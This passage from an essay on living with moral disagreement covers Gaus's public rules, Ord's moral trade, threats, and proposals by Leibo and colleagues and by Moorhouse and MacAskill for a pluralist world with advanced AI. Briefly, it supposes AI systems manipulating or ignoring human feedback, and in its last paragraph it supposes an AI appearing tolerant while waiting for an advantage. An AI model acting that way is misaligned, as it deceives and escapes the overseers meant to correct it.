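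The Kantian would rather have no rule than one that allows taking ventilators from patients, so that option is excluded. Drawing lots and favouring likely survivors remain, and both parties can accept whichever one the hospital adopts.

The procedure fails if, for every possible rule, someone would rather have no rule. In the footbridge case, a Kantian may prefer no rule to one that allows pushing, and a consequentialist may prefer no rule to one that forbids it. Each will then act on their own view, and they may end up physically fighting over whether to push the man.

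A shift in power is also a problem for Gaus. A consequentialist who gained control of the hospital could impose the rule at the top of their list. Gaus thought that people who respect one another as free and equal wouldn't do this, so his rules can survive a change in power only if people share at least that moral commitment.

### Moral trade

People with different frameworks can also help one another. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes exchanges that both parties think make the world better, each by their own standards. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul, a contractualist, gives 10% of his income to the world's poorest people but doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as Paul doesn't eat meat. Paul's view of animals doesn't change, but he finds giving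 up meat a small sacrifice for several hundred dollars a year that go to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they could agree to give the money instead to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then values the two planned gifts as much as a single gift of $500 to their own campaign. The deal gives Oxfam $2,000, so each should accept it if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

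Trade can help even when people have to choose one project together. Suppose two people each value working alone at 5, joint work on their own project at 10 and joint work on the other's project at 4. Neither will agree to join the other's project outright, but if they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect (10 + 4)/2 = 7, which is more than the 5 from working alone. But a Kantian couldn't accept a coin toss in the footbridge case, because it might require them to push.

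Victoria needs to know that Paul really has given up meat, which Ord calls factual trust. She could check on him occasionally and end the deal if he cheats. They could also each deposit money that they would lose if caught cheating. A deposit of more than $5,000 would deter someone who would save $500 by cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught. Victoria also needs to know that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and contracts can't provide it, because nobody can inspect what would have happened. He thinks it is easiest in short deals between people who know each other well.

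People's moral frameworks also affect how far others can trust them. Ord points out that most forms of consequentialism imply that people should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it wouldn't damage anyone's reputation. Rawls had a similar worry about utilitarians. A Kantian who never breaks promises is a more reliable partner, but won't trade some things.

Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this would limit moral trade but not make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that made things worse. But he doesn't discuss people who threaten to do harm unless others pay them.

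### Two proposals for a world with advanced AI

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on a single ethics. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can adopt or replace. They treat moral disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it.

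Their answer is that conventions, laws and institutions hold societies together, and that people follow these for many reasons. Someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because the procedure was fair, because the state would enforce it, because they benefit from having courts, or out of habit. For AI, they propose that:

- AI systems should know enough about their setting to judge what is appropriate there;
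- communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets;
- systems should go on learning from people's approval and disapproval;
- many overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators, should share control.

They think the greatest danger is that one agent or coalition gains overwhelming power. In the model, they would keep every side's q low. They also consider that AI systems might become powerful enough to manipulate or ignore people's feedback, and they propose designing decentralized forms of feedback that become stronger when somebody tries to manipulate them. This proposal describes what a solution would have to do, but not how to build one.

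Leibo and colleagues deny that people can be expected to converge even on questions of fact, which is a stronger claim than they need. People with different standards can still agree on facts, as Brouwer and Hilbert did, and courts rely on such agreement to establish who did what. Leibo and colleagues also allow that pluralist societies may depend on widely shared norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, which brings them closer to Rawls than their rejection of shared values suggests.

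Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought put more hope in trade. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they argue that people probably won't converge even with superintelligent advisers, because they would start from different values and reflect in different ways. But different values can leave plenty of room for a bargain. Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a few want as much wellbeing as possible in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wants. Superintelligent systems might also find more trades and make contracts impossible to break, which would solve much of Ord's problem of factual trust.

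Trade works less well if each side wants to use every galaxy for its own purpose and thinks the other's purpose worthless. If two such groups each control half the resources, each gets 50% of what it wants, and swapping galaxies won't help. They could gain only from what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good, a single use of resources that both value, such as a society of people who are both blissful and wise. If a hybrid achieved 80% of the possible value by each side's standards, both would prefer it to splitting the resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think hybrids this good are unlikely when both sides have very specific aims. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. Two people who care most about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

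Threats could undo these gains. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. Carrying out even a few threats could matter a great deal. Suppose people spend 5% of all resources on carrying out threats, and Bob thinks each unit spent this way does 20 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The harm is then 5 × 20 = 100, against 95 units of good from the remaining resources, so Bob would think the future worse than nothing. People with good morals may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last.

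They also warn about concentrated power, because people whose views nobody in power represents have no one to bargain for them. Majority rule has a similar danger, since a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly.

*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) opened a week of discussion of Forethought's series on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader argued that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely or didn't deserve attention. But the case for trade depends on how likely negative futures are, because threats could produce them, and the essay says its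 authors haven't looked deeply into threats.

### Frameworks that forbid toleration

A truce, a shared rule or a trade requires people to tolerate some acts they consider wrong, and some frameworks forbid this. Ord mentions people who believe that abortion or eating meat is the moral equivalent of murder. They may refuse a compromise that allows the practice in a separate region, since hardly anyone would accept such an arrangement for murder.

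Separation suits some frameworks better than others. A Kantian whose main duty is not to kill anyone can fulfil it while living beside people who kill. For a consequentialist, a death counts equally wherever it happens, so a border doesn't reduce the harm. But a consequentialist will accept a bargain that allows some deaths if it prevents more, while a Kantian might refuse it on principle. An arrangement that satisfies one may therefore not satisfy the other.

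The hardest case is a framework that makes suppression a duty, as many Catholics and Protestants believed it was. In 1686, Pierre Bayle, a Huguenot who had left France, gave such believers a reason for restraint. If having the true faith entitled people to persecute others, everyone who thought they had it would claim the same right. Forst, in *Political Liberalism*, credits Bayle with identifying the problem that Rawls later addressed. But a believer can reply that only those whose faith really is true have the right to persecute. Dees thinks we can't call seventeenth-century believers' intolerance irrational, given what they thought salvation required.

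Rawls admits that he has no neutral reply to people who insist that salvation justifies civil war. He writes that the rest of us may have no choice but to deny their claim, which means asserting part of our own doctrine. An overlapping consensus therefore can't include everyone. Rawls thinks such views do little damage while their holders remain a small minority with no prospect of growing, so peace with them still depends on power.

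### Which of the six conditions could people create?

Six conditions may explain the mathematicians' peace. People could create some of them for moral frameworks, at least in part.

| Condition | Could people create it? | Means | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Only for particular rules | Rules that everyone prefers to having none | Frameworks give opposite verdicts on the same act |
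| Translation | Only for verdicts | Restating one framework's verdicts in another's terms | The restated verdict gives nobody a new reason to accept it |
| Checkable rules | Yes, for agreements | Records, inspections and deposits | Nobody can check what people would have done otherwise |
| No forced joint choice | In part | Divided resources and a right to leave | Some acts harm people or animals who can't leave |
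| Separate uses | In part | Different institutions and AI systems for different communities | Many frameworks claim to cover all conduct |
| No claim to exclude | Not by institutions alone | A change of values, with penalties to stop attacks meanwhile | Some frameworks make suppression a duty |

Dividing resources is the most direct way to avoid joint choices. Land and political power are harder to divide than a software library such as Mathlib, but for nearly 500 years the Ottoman Empire shared some authority by letting Christians and Jews govern most of their own affairs in separate communities called millets. Dees notes that this worked fairly peacefully only as long as they accepted a lower position than Muslims. The Huguenots wanted enough independence to defend themselves, but the more independence they had, the less their Catholic neighbours trusted them.

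A right to leave would help people who disagree with their community's rules, provided another community will take them. It would not help young children or animals, and some of the fiercest disagreements are about acts that affect them.

Moral frameworks are hard to assign to separate uses because few are limited to one subject. A constructivist can leave a theorem to classical mathematicians and work on something else. But as Rawls points out, utilitarians apply their principle to everything from personal relationships to the law of nations. They could leave medicine to Kantians only if they thought this would produce the best results.

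Enforceable agreements could deter an attack even after one side had grown stronger, but somebody has to enforce them. The Huguenots relied on Henri IV and lost their protection when he died. If AI systems enforced the agreements, each side would need to know that the systems didn't favour the other. Whoever controlled the systems might also gain the overwhelming power that Leibo and colleagues fear. Several independent enforcers would be safer, although they would need a way to settle disputes among themselves.

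Institutions alone can't make people stop wanting to exclude others. Dees finds that self-government, democracy and free markets helped toleration grow where enough people already valued it, but did not create it. In the segregated American South, for example, a white restaurant owner who served Black customers would have lost his white ones, so the market gave him a reason to discriminate. Even in England, where toleration lasted, the Toleration Act of 1689 covered only Protestants who believed in the Trinity, and Catholics waited until 1829 for full emancipation.

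Developers may be able to train AI systems to value toleration from the start, instead of waiting for the change of values that Dees describes. But they would find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded, because as long as neither side can win, a system that values toleration may behave just like one that is waiting for an advantage.
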